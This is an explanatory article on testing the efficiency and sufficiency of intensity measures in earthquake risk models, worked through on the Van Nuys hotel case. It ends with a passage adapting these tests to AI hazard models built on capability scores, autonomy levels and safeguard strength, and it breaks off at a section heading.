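# Efficiency and sufficiency tests for choosing an intensity measure for AI hazards

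## What an intensity measure does and how engineers judge one

An intensity measure is the number a risk model uses to describe how severe an event is before estimating any damage. In an earthquake model, it might be the strongest acceleration of the ground beneath a building, and in a flood model, the depth of water at the door. A risk model for AI hazards would also need such a number. Candidates include how capable an AI system is, how far it acts without a person approving its steps, and how hard its safeguards are to defeat. If the model can describe an event by only one number, its builders have to choose among these candidates.

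Earthquake engineers have often had to choose among intensity measures, because shaking has many measurable features. Hariri-Ardebili and Saouma compared more than 70 candidates for a single concrete dam, as Khosravikia and Clayton (2020) note in *Updated evaluation metrics for optimal intensity measure selection in probabilistic seismic demand*. Engineers judge the candidates mainly by two properties. A measure is efficient if events with the same value do nearly the same damage. It is sufficient if, once its value is known, no other information about the event helps predict the damage. Luco and Cornell (2007) defined both properties to compare measures in *Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions*, and held that an accurate assessment of a building needs both.

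### From the event to the loss

The place of the measure is easiest to see in the models that insurers use. Rohatgi (2026), in *Catastrophe Modeling Insights*, describes four modules:

- The hazard module holds thousands of simulated events, each with a frequency, and computes how strong each one would be at particular places.
- The exposure module lists what stands at those places: location, type of construction, age, insured value.
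- The vulnerability module turns strength into damage by means of a damage function, often an S-shaped curve that gives the expected damage at each intensity.
- The financial module turns damage into money, after deductibles, limits and reinsurance.

The intensity measure connects hazard to vulnerability. The hazard module may simulate an event in great detail, but only the intensity value reaches the damage function, so any feature of the event that the value doesn't capture cannot affect the loss estimate. Rudman and colleagues (2024) make the same point about engineering practice in *The impact of the choice of intensity measure and seismic demand model*, where the estimates of a building's response, damage and losses all depend on the measure the analyst picked at the start.

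Magnitude, the number given in news reports, is a poor intensity measure because it describes the size of an earthquake at its source. Each earthquake has one magnitude, but the shaking varies from street to street with distance and soil. A magnitude 7 earthquake shakes a building ten kilometres away far more than a building three hundred kilometres away. Engineers therefore use magnitude one step earlier, to calculate the shaking at a site. The United States Geological Survey's *Earthquake Hazards 201* explains that, for each site on the agency's hazard maps, a computer takes every combination of magnitude and location believed possible nearby, each with its yearly probability, and calculates the resulting shaking. Adding up the probabilities, from the strongest shaking downwards, gives the chance that shaking at the site will exceed any chosen level. Magnitude and distance are not used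 after that step, and the sufficiency test checks whether it is safe to leave them out.

This literature often uses two measures of shaking. Peak ground acceleration is the largest acceleration of a particle on the ground, usually stated as a fraction of gravity, g. Spectral acceleration is roughly what a building undergoes. To compute it, engineers model the building as a weight on top of a flexible rod with the same natural period, shake the base with the recorded motion, and take the weight's largest acceleration. USGS puts the natural periods of buildings below about seven storeys at 0.2 to 0.6 seconds and those of tall buildings at 0.7 seconds or more. Motion much faster or slower than a building's natural period can do little damage to it. Spectral acceleration should therefore follow damage more closely than peak ground acceleration does, but it requires knowing something about the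 building.

### Efficiency

To test a measure, engineers assemble a record set, meaning a sample of recorded ground motions. They run each motion through a computer model of the structure and note the response, for example the largest sideways drift of one storey relative to the storey below. Then they fit a straight line on logarithmic scales:

ln(response) = a + b · ln(IM) + error

Here IM is the value of the intensity measure, a and b are the fitted constants, and the error is each record's deviation from the fitted line. The standard deviation of those errors is the residual scatter, s. Engineers usually estimate s by summing the squared errors, dividing by the number of records minus two, and taking the square root. A measure with a smaller s is more efficient.

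Because the scale is logarithmic, s = 0.4 means that about two thirds of events fall within a factor of 1.5 of the fitted curve. Khosravikia and Clayton ran 640 analyses on 64 computer models of Texas highway bridges, using ground motions from earthquakes induced by oil and gas operations. For the rotation of the bridge columns, s was 0.73 with peak ground velocity, 1.02 with peak ground acceleration and 1.24 with peak ground displacement. About two thirds of the rotations therefore fell within a factor of about two of the curve for velocity, but only within a factor of about three and a half for displacement. Khosravikia and Clayton also warn against comparing s between different responses, because a quantity that ranges widely will show more scatter whatever the measure.

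Efficiency matters because each analysis takes computing time, and the number needed rises with the square of the scatter. With n records, the standard error of the estimated median response is about s/√n, where s is the scatter. Shome and Cornell (1999), in *Probabilistic Seismic Demand Analysis of Nonlinear Structures*, found s close to 0.40 for the drift of a five-storey steel building after scaling the records to a common spectral acceleration at the building's natural period. A standard error of 15% then takes seven analyses, since 0.40/√7 is about 0.15. For unscaled records from earthquakes of similar magnitude and distance, s was above 0.7. Scaling roughly halved the scatter, which reduced the number of records needed by about 75%.

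Miranda and Dávalos (2017), in *Development and Evaluation of Ground Motion Intensities for Record Selection and Scaling*, give a stricter version of the rule. To be 95% confident that the estimated median lies within a margin X of the truth, one needs

n = 4 · (s / X)²

A margin of 0.1 requires 64 analyses when s = 0.4 and 16 when s = 0.2. Marafi, Berman and Eberhard (2017) observe in *A New Intensity Measure That Accounts for the Effects of Spectral Acceleration* that a perfect measure would need only one analysis, because every record with the same value would produce the same response. Their measure, which combines spectral acceleration with the duration of the shaking and the shape of its spectrum, reduced the average scatter at collapse across 30 concrete frames from 0.40 to 0.27. By the square rule, that reduction means a little under half as many analyses are needed.

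Beyond a certain point, adding records reduces the total uncertainty only slightly. Shome and Cornell suppose that uncertainty about the structure, its materials and the way the engineer models it already contributes 30%. Five analyses then leave a total of about 36%, and seven leave about 34%. More records estimate the curve more precisely, but they don't reduce s, so the next earthquake will still fall somewhere off the curve. A risk estimate has to allow for that scatter, because an unusually damaging record at moderate shaking can do the damage expected from severe shaking.

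### Sufficiency

Formally, a measure is sufficient with respect to magnitude M and distance R if

P(response | IM, M, R) = P(response | IM)

This means that, among events with the same intensity value, the distribution of the response is the same for large distant earthquakes as for small close ones. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Magnitude can still affect the response a great deal, but only through the intensity value.

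USGS gives sufficiency as a reason to prefer spectral acceleration. It reports that some researchers have shown that, for a given structure, the link between spectral acceleration and damaging response depends only weakly on magnitude and distance, which is not true of the peak ground measures. Shome and Cornell found something similar for their steel frames, and found that duration made no substantial difference either. They cautioned that their models left out structures that lose strength as they sway, whose response might depend on duration. Marafi and colleagues later found that duration had no significant effect on their ductile concrete frames, but that simple models of deteriorating structures, especially the brittle one, were more sensitive to it. A measure can therefore be sufficient for one structure and insufficient for another. Luco and Cornell allowed for this by testing their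 measures on three different buildings, using both ordinary motions and motions recorded close to the fault. One of their measures was relatively efficient and sufficient in every case.

The usual test of sufficiency uses the errors left over from the efficiency regression. If the measure is sufficient, those errors don't depend on magnitude or distance. The engineer plots them against magnitude, fits a line, and checks whether it slopes, then does the same for distance. The p-value of the slope is the probability of seeing a trend at least that steep if there were none. Khosravikia and Clayton report that earlier studies set the threshold at 5%, 1% or 0.1%, and called the measure insufficient when the p-value fell below it.

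This test is weaker than it looks. With few records, even a serious trend can fail to reach statistical significance, and with thousands a trivial one will reach it, so the size of the slope matters as much as its p-value. The test also covers only the properties that somebody thought to plot, and only over the range in the record set. If every record comes from an earthquake of about the same magnitude, the plot against magnitude will show no trend, whether or not one exists over a wider range.

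### How an insufficient measure biases the estimate

Engineers can make up for low efficiency by running more analyses, which costs money. Insufficiency does a different kind of harm. Jack Baker and Allin Cornell traced how it arises and measured the effect on a hotel in Van Nuys, California.

Suppose that the response depends on the intensity measure and on some second property x, such as duration. Write P(im, x) for the probability that the response passes a chosen threshold, say collapse, in an event with intensity im and second property x. Events of intensity im at the building's site come with some mix of values of x. The true probability of collapse at that intensity is the average over this mix:

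P_true(im) = Σ P(im, x) · f_site(x | im)

where f_site(x | im) is the share of events at the site, among those with intensity im, that have the value x. (For a continuous property the sum becomes an integral.) An engineer who has left x out of the measure never computes this average. The engineer pools the analyses at each intensity and counts collapses, and the pooling weights each value of x by how often it happens to occur among the records:

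P_estimated(im) = Σ P(im, x) · f_records(x | im)

The two sums differ only in their weights. If the measure is sufficient, P(im, x) is the same for every x, and because the weights add up to one in both sums, the results agree. If it is insufficient, the estimate describes a hypothetical site where earthquakes have the same mix of x as the record set.

In a hypothetical example, shaking of a given intensity causes collapse in 30% of long earthquakes and 10% of short ones. A record set with equal numbers of each gives an estimated collapse rate of 20%. If four in five earthquakes of that intensity at the site are long, the true rate is 26%. Adding a thousand records with the same even split would make the engineer more confident in the 20% estimate without correcting it.

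The error then biases the risk estimate, even if the hazard map is perfect. The yearly rate of collapse is the sum, over all intensities, of the probability of collapse at each intensity times the yearly rate of that intensity, so a bias in the collapse probabilities carries into the total.

Baker and Cornell give two remedies, one for each way of making the sums agree. One is to add x to the measure, which then becomes a short list of numbers. The engineer estimates P(im, x) and weights it by the site's mix, which requires knowing how often each combination of im and x occurs there. When Shome and Cornell wrote, such hazard calculations were new and their results were not readily available. The other remedy is to keep the single number and choose records whose mix of x at each intensity matches what the site would produce. This also requires knowing the site's mix, and a record set that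 suits one site or intensity may not suit another.

A building that Miranda and Dávalos analysed shows how much efficiency and sufficiency can differ. They scaled each of 265 earthquake records up until it collapsed a model of a four-storey steel frame. The spectral acceleration at collapse ranged from 0.51 g to 3.25 g, with a median of 1.0 g and a scatter of 0.39. Spectral acceleration alone leaves out epsilon, the number of standard deviations by which a record's spectral acceleration exceeds the typical value for its magnitude and distance. Epsilon is a rough proxy for the shape of the record's spectrum, and records with a high epsilon needed more scaling to collapse the frame. The line fitted to the results implies that the records had an average epsilon close to zero, whereas the shaking that contributed most to the risk of collapse at the building's site in Los Angeles had an epsilon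 of 1.8.

When Miranda and Dávalos corrected for the difference, the median rose to 1.34 g, so the uncorrected analysis had understated the frame's strength by about a quarter. The scatter fell only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.36, and they conclude that the corrected measure is still inefficient.

Epsilon accounted for about 13% of the variance among the records, so removing its effect lowers the standard deviation by only about 7%. The bias depends on the slope of the trend multiplied by the gap in epsilon between the records and the site, which was wide here. An engineer who looked only at scatter would have concluded that epsilon was hardly worth including.

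The same reasoning explains how a measure can be efficient without being sufficient. If x hardly varies across a record set, it adds almost nothing to the scatter, so s can be very small and the residuals show no trend. The estimate will then be precise but wrong for any site where x takes another value.

### Practicality, proficiency and hazard computability

Engineers also use several other criteria, two of which depend on the slope b in the efficiency regression. Practicality is the slope itself. If b is near zero, the response hardly changes as the intensity rises, so the measure is of little use for prediction. Proficiency is the ratio s/b, and lower is better. It measures how much the intensity needed to reach a given response varies from record to record.

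Khosravikia and Clayton rightly object to both, because the slope depends on how widely the values of a measure spread. Squaring a measure, for example, keeps the same information and leaves the same scatter, but it doubles the range of the measure's logarithm, so b halves and s/b doubles. Something similar happened in their bridge data. Arias intensity, which adds up the squared acceleration over the whole record, had less scatter for column rotation than peak ground acceleration (0.92 against 1.02). But its slope was also lower (0.56 against 1.05), so s/b made it look much worse (1.64 against 0.97). They propose to replace the slope with the share of the observed range of responses that the fitted line covers, which does not depend on the units or spread of the measure. Their objection matters when comparing AI measures, which are built on quite different scales.

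A newer criterion, relative sufficiency, compares two measures directly. For each record, engineers calculate the probability of the observed response under each measure's regression and divide the second measure's probability by the first's. They average the base-2 logarithm of this ratio over the records to get a result in bits, and a positive value favours the second measure. The software documentation *Intensity Measure Selection*, from the Global Earthquake Model (GEM) Foundation, uses relative sufficiency as its central metric, following work by Ebrahimian and Jalayer, and also includes efficiency and proficiency. In the simplest case, with two straight-line regressions of constant scatter, the average reduces to the logarithm of the ratio of the two scatters, so halving the scatter gains one bit. In that form, relative sufficiency rewards efficiency, despite its name, and does not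 reveal whether the record set has the wrong mix.

Hazard computability is how easily engineers can estimate how often each value of the measure will occur. Maps already exist for peak ground acceleration and for spectral acceleration at a few standard periods, but a measure tailored to one building may need its own calculation. This difference can decide which measure engineers choose. Padgett, Nielson and DesRoches (2008), in *Selection of optimal intensity measures in probabilistic seismic demand models of highway bridge portfolios*, compared ten measures for a class of steel girder bridges with varying geometry and materials. Peak ground acceleration and spectral acceleration at the bridge's natural period performed best with synthetic ground motions, and cumulative absolute velocity was also close to the best with recorded motions. After considering hazard computability, they chose peak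 ground acceleration, although earlier studies of single structures had found that spectral measures perform better.

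## A worked case from earthquake engineering: the Van Nuys hotel

In *Information-Based Relative Sufficiency of Some Alternative Ground Motion Intensity Measures*, Jalayer, Beck and Zareian compare eight intensity measures using the Van Nuys hotel that Baker and Cornell also studied. They rank the measures twice, first on 30 real earthquake records and then on 2,000 simulated motions weighted to suit the site. The two rankings differ, and most of the case's lessons come from the reasons they differ.

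The hotel has seven storeys, is about 20 metres tall, and has an older concrete frame whose columns cannot deform far before they lose strength. Jalayer and colleagues modelled it in two dimensions, along its longer side, with beams and columns that weaken as the shaking continues. In the model's first mode of vibration, all the storeys sway together, back and forth once every 1.5 seconds. In the faster second mode, the upper storeys move in the opposite direction to the lower ones. The response is the largest drift between storeys, as a fraction of the storey's height. All 30 ground-motion records come from stiff soil, 15 to 35 kilometres from earthquakes no stronger than magnitude 7.

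Five of the eight measures are single numbers:

- Peak ground acceleration.
- Spectral acceleration at the first-mode period, which serves as the reference for all the others.
- A two-period average: the spectral accelerations at the first and second periods, multiplied together, with the square root taken.
- A two-mode drift estimate, which works out how much each of the two modes would contribute to the drift if the building stayed elastic, and combines the two contributions.
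- Luco and Cornell's measure, which is the two-mode estimate with a correction for yielding.

The other three are pairs of numbers: peak ground acceleration and magnitude, spectral acceleration and epsilon, and the spectral accelerations at the two periods, kept separate.

| Measure | Residual scatter | Relative sufficiency, 30 records (bits) | Relative sufficiency, site-weighted simulation (bits) |
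|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral acceleration (reference) | 0.144 | 0 | 0 |
| Peak ground acceleration | 0.366 | −1.330 | −1.020 |
| Peak ground acceleration, magnitude | 0.358 | −1.280 | −0.015 |
| Spectral acceleration, epsilon | 0.146 | +0.011 | not calculated |
| Spectral accelerations at two periods | 0.133 | +0.140 | +0.330 |
| Two-period average | 0.182 | −0.338 | +0.542 |
| Two-mode drift estimate | 0.133 | +0.115 | +0.560 |
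| Luco and Cornell's measure | 0.395 | −1.450 | −1.620 |

By the square rule, the values in the scatter column mean that an engineer using peak ground acceleration needs about (0.3656 / 0.1444)² ≈ 6.4 times as many records as one using spectral acceleration for the same precision. To estimate the median drift to within a margin of 0.1, by the rule that Miranda and Dávalos give, an engineer would need 54 analyses with peak ground acceleration and 9 with spectral acceleration.

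Fixed thresholds would not have shown this difference. Ebrahimian, Jalayer and colleagues (2015), in *Preliminary ranking of alternative scalar and vector intensity measures of ground shaking*, report that engineers normally regard a scatter of 0.2 to 0.3 as good and 0.3 to 0.4 as acceptable. Every measure in the table passes on that scale. A measure can also have low scatter just because the response barely varies. In one of their cases, a four-storey building on isolating bearings, cumulative absolute displacement had an acceptable scatter of 0.37 but accounted for only a third of the variance in drift, and they rejected it.

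### Relative sufficiency in bits

The two right-hand columns of the table use a unit from information theory. If a forecast gives an event a probability of one in eight and the event happens, the forecast was missing 3 bits of information, because 2³ = 8. A better forecast would have given the event a higher probability and missed fewer bits. Jalayer and colleagues treat each intensity measure as a forecaster of drift. The relative sufficiency of measure IM₂ compared with measure IM₁ is

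I(IM₂ relative to IM₁) = average of log₂ [ p(drift | IM₂) / p(drift | IM₁) ]

where p(drift | IM) is the probability density that a measure's regression assigns to the drift that actually occurred. The average runs over all the ground motions that could happen at the site, each weighted by how likely it is. A result of +1 bit means that IM₂ typically gave the true drift twice the density that IM₁ gave it. The −1.33 bits for peak ground acceleration mean that it gave the true drifts only about 40% of the density that spectral acceleration did.

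Nobody has a complete list of the motions that could happen at a site. The simple version of the calculation therefore averages over the same 30 records that supplied the regressions. With this shortcut, as noted earlier, relative sufficiency only measures efficiency again, in bits. Jalayer and colleagues don't say so, but it follows from their formula. Each regression forecasts a bell curve for the logarithm of drift, centred on the fitted line and with standard deviation s. If a record lies a distance r from the line, the logarithm of its density is

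ln p = c − ln s − r² / (2s²)

where c is the same for every measure. Averaging over the records, subtracting one measure from the other and converting to bits gives

I = log₂(s₁ / s₂) + 0.72 · (m₁ − m₂)

where m is a measure's misfit, the average of r²/s². But s² is itself the sum of the squared errors divided by n − 2, so on the fitting records the misfit is always (n − 2)/n. With 30 records it is 28/30 for every single-number measure, good or bad. The second term vanishes, and what remains is the logarithm of the ratio of scatters.

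The published figures agree with the formula. For peak ground acceleration, log₂(0.1444 / 0.3656) is about −1.34, and the reported value is −1.33. For a pair of numbers, the regression has one more fitted constant, which lowers the misfit to 27/30 and adds 0.024 bits. With this correction, the formula matches all seven reported values to within about 0.01. Adding epsilon to spectral acceleration slightly increased the scatter, but the pair still scores +0.011 bits, entirely because of the extra constant.

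Ebrahimian and colleagues used the simple version to rank 38 measures on two Italian concrete frames, and found "perfect harmony" between the most efficient measures and the most sufficient ones. The algebra almost guarantees this agreement for any building, so it is not evidence that efficient measures tend to be sufficient. They call their ranking preliminary and warn that averaging over a small record set treats every record as equally likely and can give inaccurate results.

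The name "relative sufficiency" makes sense because Jalayer and colleagues changed the definition of sufficiency. Luco and Cornell tested whether magnitude or distance adds information about drift beyond the intensity value, whereas Jalayer and colleagues ask whether anything in the full record of the shaking does. If the structural model is taken as exact, the full record determines the drift, so any scatter in drift at a given intensity value is a shortfall in sufficiency. This stricter standard is reasonable, but a number based on it can't show that magnitude matters at the site unless the averaging covers the site's earthquakes.

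### The calculation weighted to the site

For the refined calculation, Jalayer and colleagues first used deaggregation, which works back from a site's hazard estimate to find which combinations of magnitude and distance produce the shaking there. They drew magnitudes and distances from the resulting distribution, used a model by Atkinson and Silva to generate an artificial ground motion for each pair, and ran the building model on 2,000 of these motions. They excluded six runs that ended in collapse or failed to converge numerically. They could not score epsilon this way because the motions were not real recordings.

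The score for peak ground acceleration with magnitude changed the most, from −1.280 bits on the 30 records to −0.015 on the simulated motions, where it practically tied with spectral acceleration. Adding magnitude to peak ground acceleration improved the score by 0.05 bits on the 30 records (from −1.330 to −1.280) and by 1.0 bit on the simulated motions. Comparing a measure with and without one extra property comes close to Luco and Cornell's original question, and the answer depended almost wholly on which motions were averaged.

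Jalayer and colleagues suggest that the record set hid the importance of magnitude because the errors from the peak-acceleration regression showed little or no trend with it. Their published coefficients nevertheless give a steep slope, with 87% more drift for each additional unit of magnitude at the same peak acceleration. Yet including magnitude reduced the scatter only from 0.366 to 0.358. Both results can hold only if magnitude varied little across the records, and the figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.16 units after allowing for peak acceleration. This made the slope very uncertain. Its p-value works out at about 0.14, so peak ground acceleration would have passed the sufficiency test with respect to magnitude at the usual 5% threshold.

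Magnitude plausibly matters here because larger earthquakes produce relatively more slow shaking, which is what moves a building with a period of 1.5 seconds. Peak ground acceleration mostly reflects fast shaking, so it misses this difference, which spectral acceleration at 1.5 seconds measures directly.

The two-period average also changed rank, going from −0.338 bits to +0.542. It weights the two periods equally. The pair of separate spectral accelerations contains the same information, but its weights are fitted by regression, so it had to fit the 30 records at least as well as the average did. The fitted weight on the first period was about five times the weight on the second. On the simulated motions, though, the equal weights scored 0.542 bits and the fitted weights 0.330, so the fitted weights suited the records better than the site.

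Some of these gains arise because the reference measure, spectral acceleration, performed worse on the simulated motions. Jalayer and colleagues appear to have kept the regressions fitted to the 30 records and changed only the motions in the average. If so, the misfit terms in the formula no longer cancel, and the near-tie for peak acceleration with magnitude implies that spectral acceleration has a misfit of at least 1.8, compared with about 1 for a well-calibrated forecast. Its typical error on the simulated motions would then be at least 0.19, a third more than the 0.144 estimated from the records. A measure with very low scatter on a narrow record set produces forecasts with a narrow spread, and the formula penalises it heavily when new events fall far from the regression line.

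The shifts between the columns are harder to interpret because the mix of magnitudes and distances changed at the same time as simulated records replaced real ones. Jalayer and colleagues consider the refined results more defensible, and they are clearly right about the mix of earthquakes, but it is unknown how much of each shift comes from the simulator. A third run, with simulated motions confined to the magnitudes and distances of the 30 real records, would have separated the two effects.

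### Why a recommended measure came last

Luco and Cornell's measure finished last in both columns, although they had found it, or a close relative, relatively efficient and sufficient on three other buildings. Its construction explains most of this. The measure is a product:

[ drift of a yielding oscillator / drift of an elastic oscillator ] × two-mode drift estimate

Both oscillators have the building's first-mode period. The elastic one springs back however far it moves, while the yielding one deforms permanently beyond a certain displacement. The ratio therefore adjusts the elastic estimate for how damage changes the building's movement.

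To set the yielding behaviour, engineers push a computer model of the building sideways with a steadily increasing load and plot the resisting force against the roof drift. *Predictors of Seismic Demand of SMRF Buildings Considering Post-Elastic Mode Shape* (Mori, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2004) describes the usual fit, a sloping line up to the yield point followed by a flat line at the peak force. The flat line represents a building that keeps its full strength as it deforms, as many steel frames roughly do. The Van Nuys hotel, however, reaches its maximum strength at a drift of only 1.8% and then weakens steeply. Jalayer and colleagues explain that the building behaves more or less elastically before that point, and that runs that went far beyond it could end in collapse and drop out of the comparison. The remaining responses were nearly elastic, so there was little yielding to correct for.

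The table allows a direct check, because the two-mode drift estimate is the same measure without the correction. The correction nearly triples the scatter, from 0.133 to 0.395. In the simulation, the uncorrected version ranked first and the corrected version last, 2.2 bits apart.

Luco and Cornell knew that the correction had limits. Mori and colleagues, including both of them, tested the measure on steel frames and reported a scatter of 0.21 for the maximum drift of a nine-storey Japanese design. They found it considerably better than a purely elastic measure, but it missed the large drifts that arise when yielding concentrates in a few storeys. On the nine-storey frame, the true maximum drift was typically 21% larger than predicted. The measure does well on buildings that yield gradually and keep their strength, so it is a poor match for the hotel.

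### Other buildings, responses and record sets

The measures that did best at Van Nuys all use the second mode. Jalayer, Beck and Zareian (2011) conclude in *Analyzing the Sufficiency of Alternative Scalar and Vector Intensity Measures*, the journal version of the study, that the three most informative measures depend only on spectral values at the periods of the first two modes. This finding is about drift in one concrete frame, and other measures did best in studies of other structures.

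Ebrahimian and colleagues tested their frames with fixed foundations and on isolating bearings, which let the ground move beneath the building. Spectral acceleration alone was a good choice for predicting drift in the fixed frames under ordinary earthquakes. For records from close to a fault, which can contain a single large pulse, measures that combine two or three quantities to describe more of the spectrum did better. For drift in the frames on bearings, the efficient measures included ones that sum the shaking over a range of periods, but not spectral acceleration. The choice of measure also depended on the response being predicted. Peak ground acceleration was suitable for predicting peak floor acceleration, which damages ceilings and equipment, in the same fixed frames, but it was one of the worst measures for drift at Van Nuys. Dahal, Burton and Handcock (2023), in *Comparative assessment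 of alternative methods for evaluating the optimality*, compared ten measures on ten wood-framed houses and apartment buildings and found that peak ground acceleration and spectral acceleration were the most sufficient.

Dahal and colleagues also use a version of the information measure that tests sufficiency separately from efficiency. They forecast the response from the intensity value alone, forecast it again with magnitude or distance added, and measure how far apart the two forecasts are. An intensity measure with wide scatter can score well on this test if magnitude and distance add nothing. The method still depends on a record set varied enough to reveal their effect.

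A set of records can be too uniform for ranking the measures. Cantagallo, De Risi and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficiency assessment of intensity measures for natural and spectral-matched ground motion records*, compared eight measures using 20 pairs of natural records and the same 20 pairs after software had adjusted each to match the spectrum in the building code. With the natural records, one measure was clearly best. With the adjusted records, the building's responses were so similar that the ordinary regression could not rank the measures, and Cantagallo and colleagues had to scale the records up and down to create enough variation. Engineers adjust records to reduce scatter and run fewer analyses, but this removes the differences needed to compare measures.

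The Van Nuys results also depend on the assumption that the data follow a straight line on logarithmic scales with the same scatter at all intensities, and fitting another curve could change the order. Rudman and colleagues tested this kind of dependence on a three-storey steel office building. They simulated 100 sets of 1,000 earthquakes and counted how often the building exceeded each level of response, without using an intensity measure. They then compared that count with estimates from 15 measures, each combined with five ways of modelling the response. The most accurate combination was Arias intensity with a model that sorts the runs into bins by intensity and fits no curve, provided there were enough runs to fill the bins. Measures based on ground displacement and duration did worst with every model.

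Excluding collapses is the most serious limitation for estimating losses. Only six runs in 2,000 collapsed, but a collapse costs far more than any drift the building survives, and a measure that predicts moderate drift well may predict collapse badly. Epsilon, for example, did not improve the forecast of drift at Van Nuys, but it had a considerable effect on the collapse strength of the steel frame that Miranda and Dávalos analysed.

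## How the two tests carry over to AI

Nobody appears to have published both tests for a measure of AI hazards, so the case for using them rests on an analogy with earthquakes. The formulas carry over unchanged, but a modeller has to decide what replaces the earthquake, the building and the drift, and some of those decisions affect the result.

### Events, records and responses

An AI event is an occasion on which a system could harm somebody, such as a criminal's single attempt to break into a company's network with a model's help. The response is what happens to the target, such as whether the attack succeeds, how many steps the attacker completes, or how much money the company loses. A record is one test run, in which a model attacks a copy of such a network and testers note the outcome.

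| Term | Earthquakes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Shaking at one site in one earthquake | One attempt or run in which an AI system could harm a target |
| Description of the source | Magnitude, distance | Training compute, developer, release date |
| Intensity measure | Spectral acceleration | Capability score, autonomy level, safeguard strength |
| Target | A building | A company, a computer network, a city's population |
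| Record | One ground motion, run through a model of the building | One test run, with its full set-up |
| Response | Drift between storeys | Attack success, steps completed, financial loss |
| The site's mix | The earthquakes likely to shake the site | The models in use, their safeguards and their users |

A modeller could instead treat the release of an AI model as the event. However, there are few releases, whereas testers can repeat an attempt hundreds of times, so attempts suit a regression better. But attempts aren't independent. Once somebody finds a way round a model's safeguards, it works for everyone who hears of it, and many attacks may succeed in the same week. A model of total losses has to account for this dependence separately, as it does when an earthquake damages thousands of buildings at once.

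*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the abilities of the most advanced systems depend on context, prompting, the tools connected to them and the other systems they interact with. The model's name is therefore not enough to describe an event. A useful record of the "full set-up" in the table also lists the instructions, tools, safeguards and token budget, which is the amount of text the model may process before testers stop it.

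Suppose the same AI agent attacks two companies and breaks into only the one with outdated software. The companies differ in vulnerability, just as a brick house collapses in shaking that a steel frame survives. This doesn't count against the intensity measure, because the modeller can give each kind of target its own damage function. But if two agents with equal capability scores attack identical networks and the one with the larger token budget succeeds more often, the score is insufficient because it omits a feature of the event that affects the damage. Safeguards can be treated either as part of the event, because they limit the help an attacker gets, or as one of the target's defences.

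Incident data can blur the distinction because attackers, unlike earthquakes, choose their targets. If people with weaker models attack poorly defended companies, weak models may appear to do as much damage as strong ones, and capability will look like a bad predictor of damage. Running every model against the same targets avoids this problem. Testers should still use several kinds of target, since sufficiency may vary with the target, as it does with the building in earthquake engineering.

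In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat capability scores much like an intensity measure, as proxies for the hazard and inputs to a risk model whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. They warn that capability-based analyses often miss the attacker's behaviour, the details of the target and the exact path to harm. The details of the target belong in the damage function. The attacker's behaviour is a feature of the event, so if it changes the damage at a given capability score, the score is insufficient.

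### Capability, autonomy and safeguards

A capability score summarises how well a model performs on tasks. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI introduced in October 2025. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, or standard tests, and requires results from at least four of them for each model. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the results on each benchmark, which in its standard form is

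expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and k sets how steep the curve is. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score about half. Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together, using the fact that many models have taken the same benchmarks. A benchmark reveals little about models that score near 0% or 100% on it, so a mixture of easy and hard ones allows comparisons between models released years apart.

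The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores have meaning. When the index began, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. Equal steps in the index thus correspond to equal multiples of the time horizon, so the index already behaves like a logarithm. An efficiency regression should use the index as it stands, because taking its logarithm would make the fit depend on where Epoch AI put the zero.

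Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave GPT-6 Astra 169 and the new Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2* lists the best score as 173. It gives GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, a score of 155, which ranks 44th of 242 models. The model ranked second when it was released.

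These small disagreements probably arise because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can shift a model's score even if its own results haven't changed. By contrast, the spectral acceleration of a recorded earthquake doesn't change when another earthquake occurs. Anyone who fits a damage function to the index has to note which version they used and refit the function when the index changes.

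A general index can also rank models in the wrong order for a particular harm. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If the harm depends on writing software, the general index ranks the wrong model higher. Epoch AI also publishes a cybersecurity version, which includes benchmarks that the general index leaves out. As with spectral acceleration, a modeller who uses the specialised measure has to know what kind of damage to expect.

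There is little direct evidence of the index's efficiency. The news site Aigazine reported that it predicts METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.92, which would leave a residual scatter of about 28% of the original spread, since √(1 − 0.92) ≈ 0.28. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because R² rises with the range of models in the sample and the time horizon measures capability, not harm. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial closer to a practical outcome. Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work tasks, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Because all six failed, this pass-or-fail result can't show whether the index predicts performance at work.

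An autonomy level grades how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. It depends more on how people use a model than on the model itself, since the same model can answer questions in a chat window or run unattended for days. The levels are ordered categories, so level 4 does not mean twice the autonomy of level 2. A regression should therefore estimate a separate effect for each level instead of fitting a line through the level numbers.

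Safeguard strength measures how hard it is to get harmful help from a model despite its provider's protections. A capability score may not reflect it at all. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 should therefore score about the same on most benchmarks, but an attacker would much prefer Mythos.

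### Training compute and the European threshold

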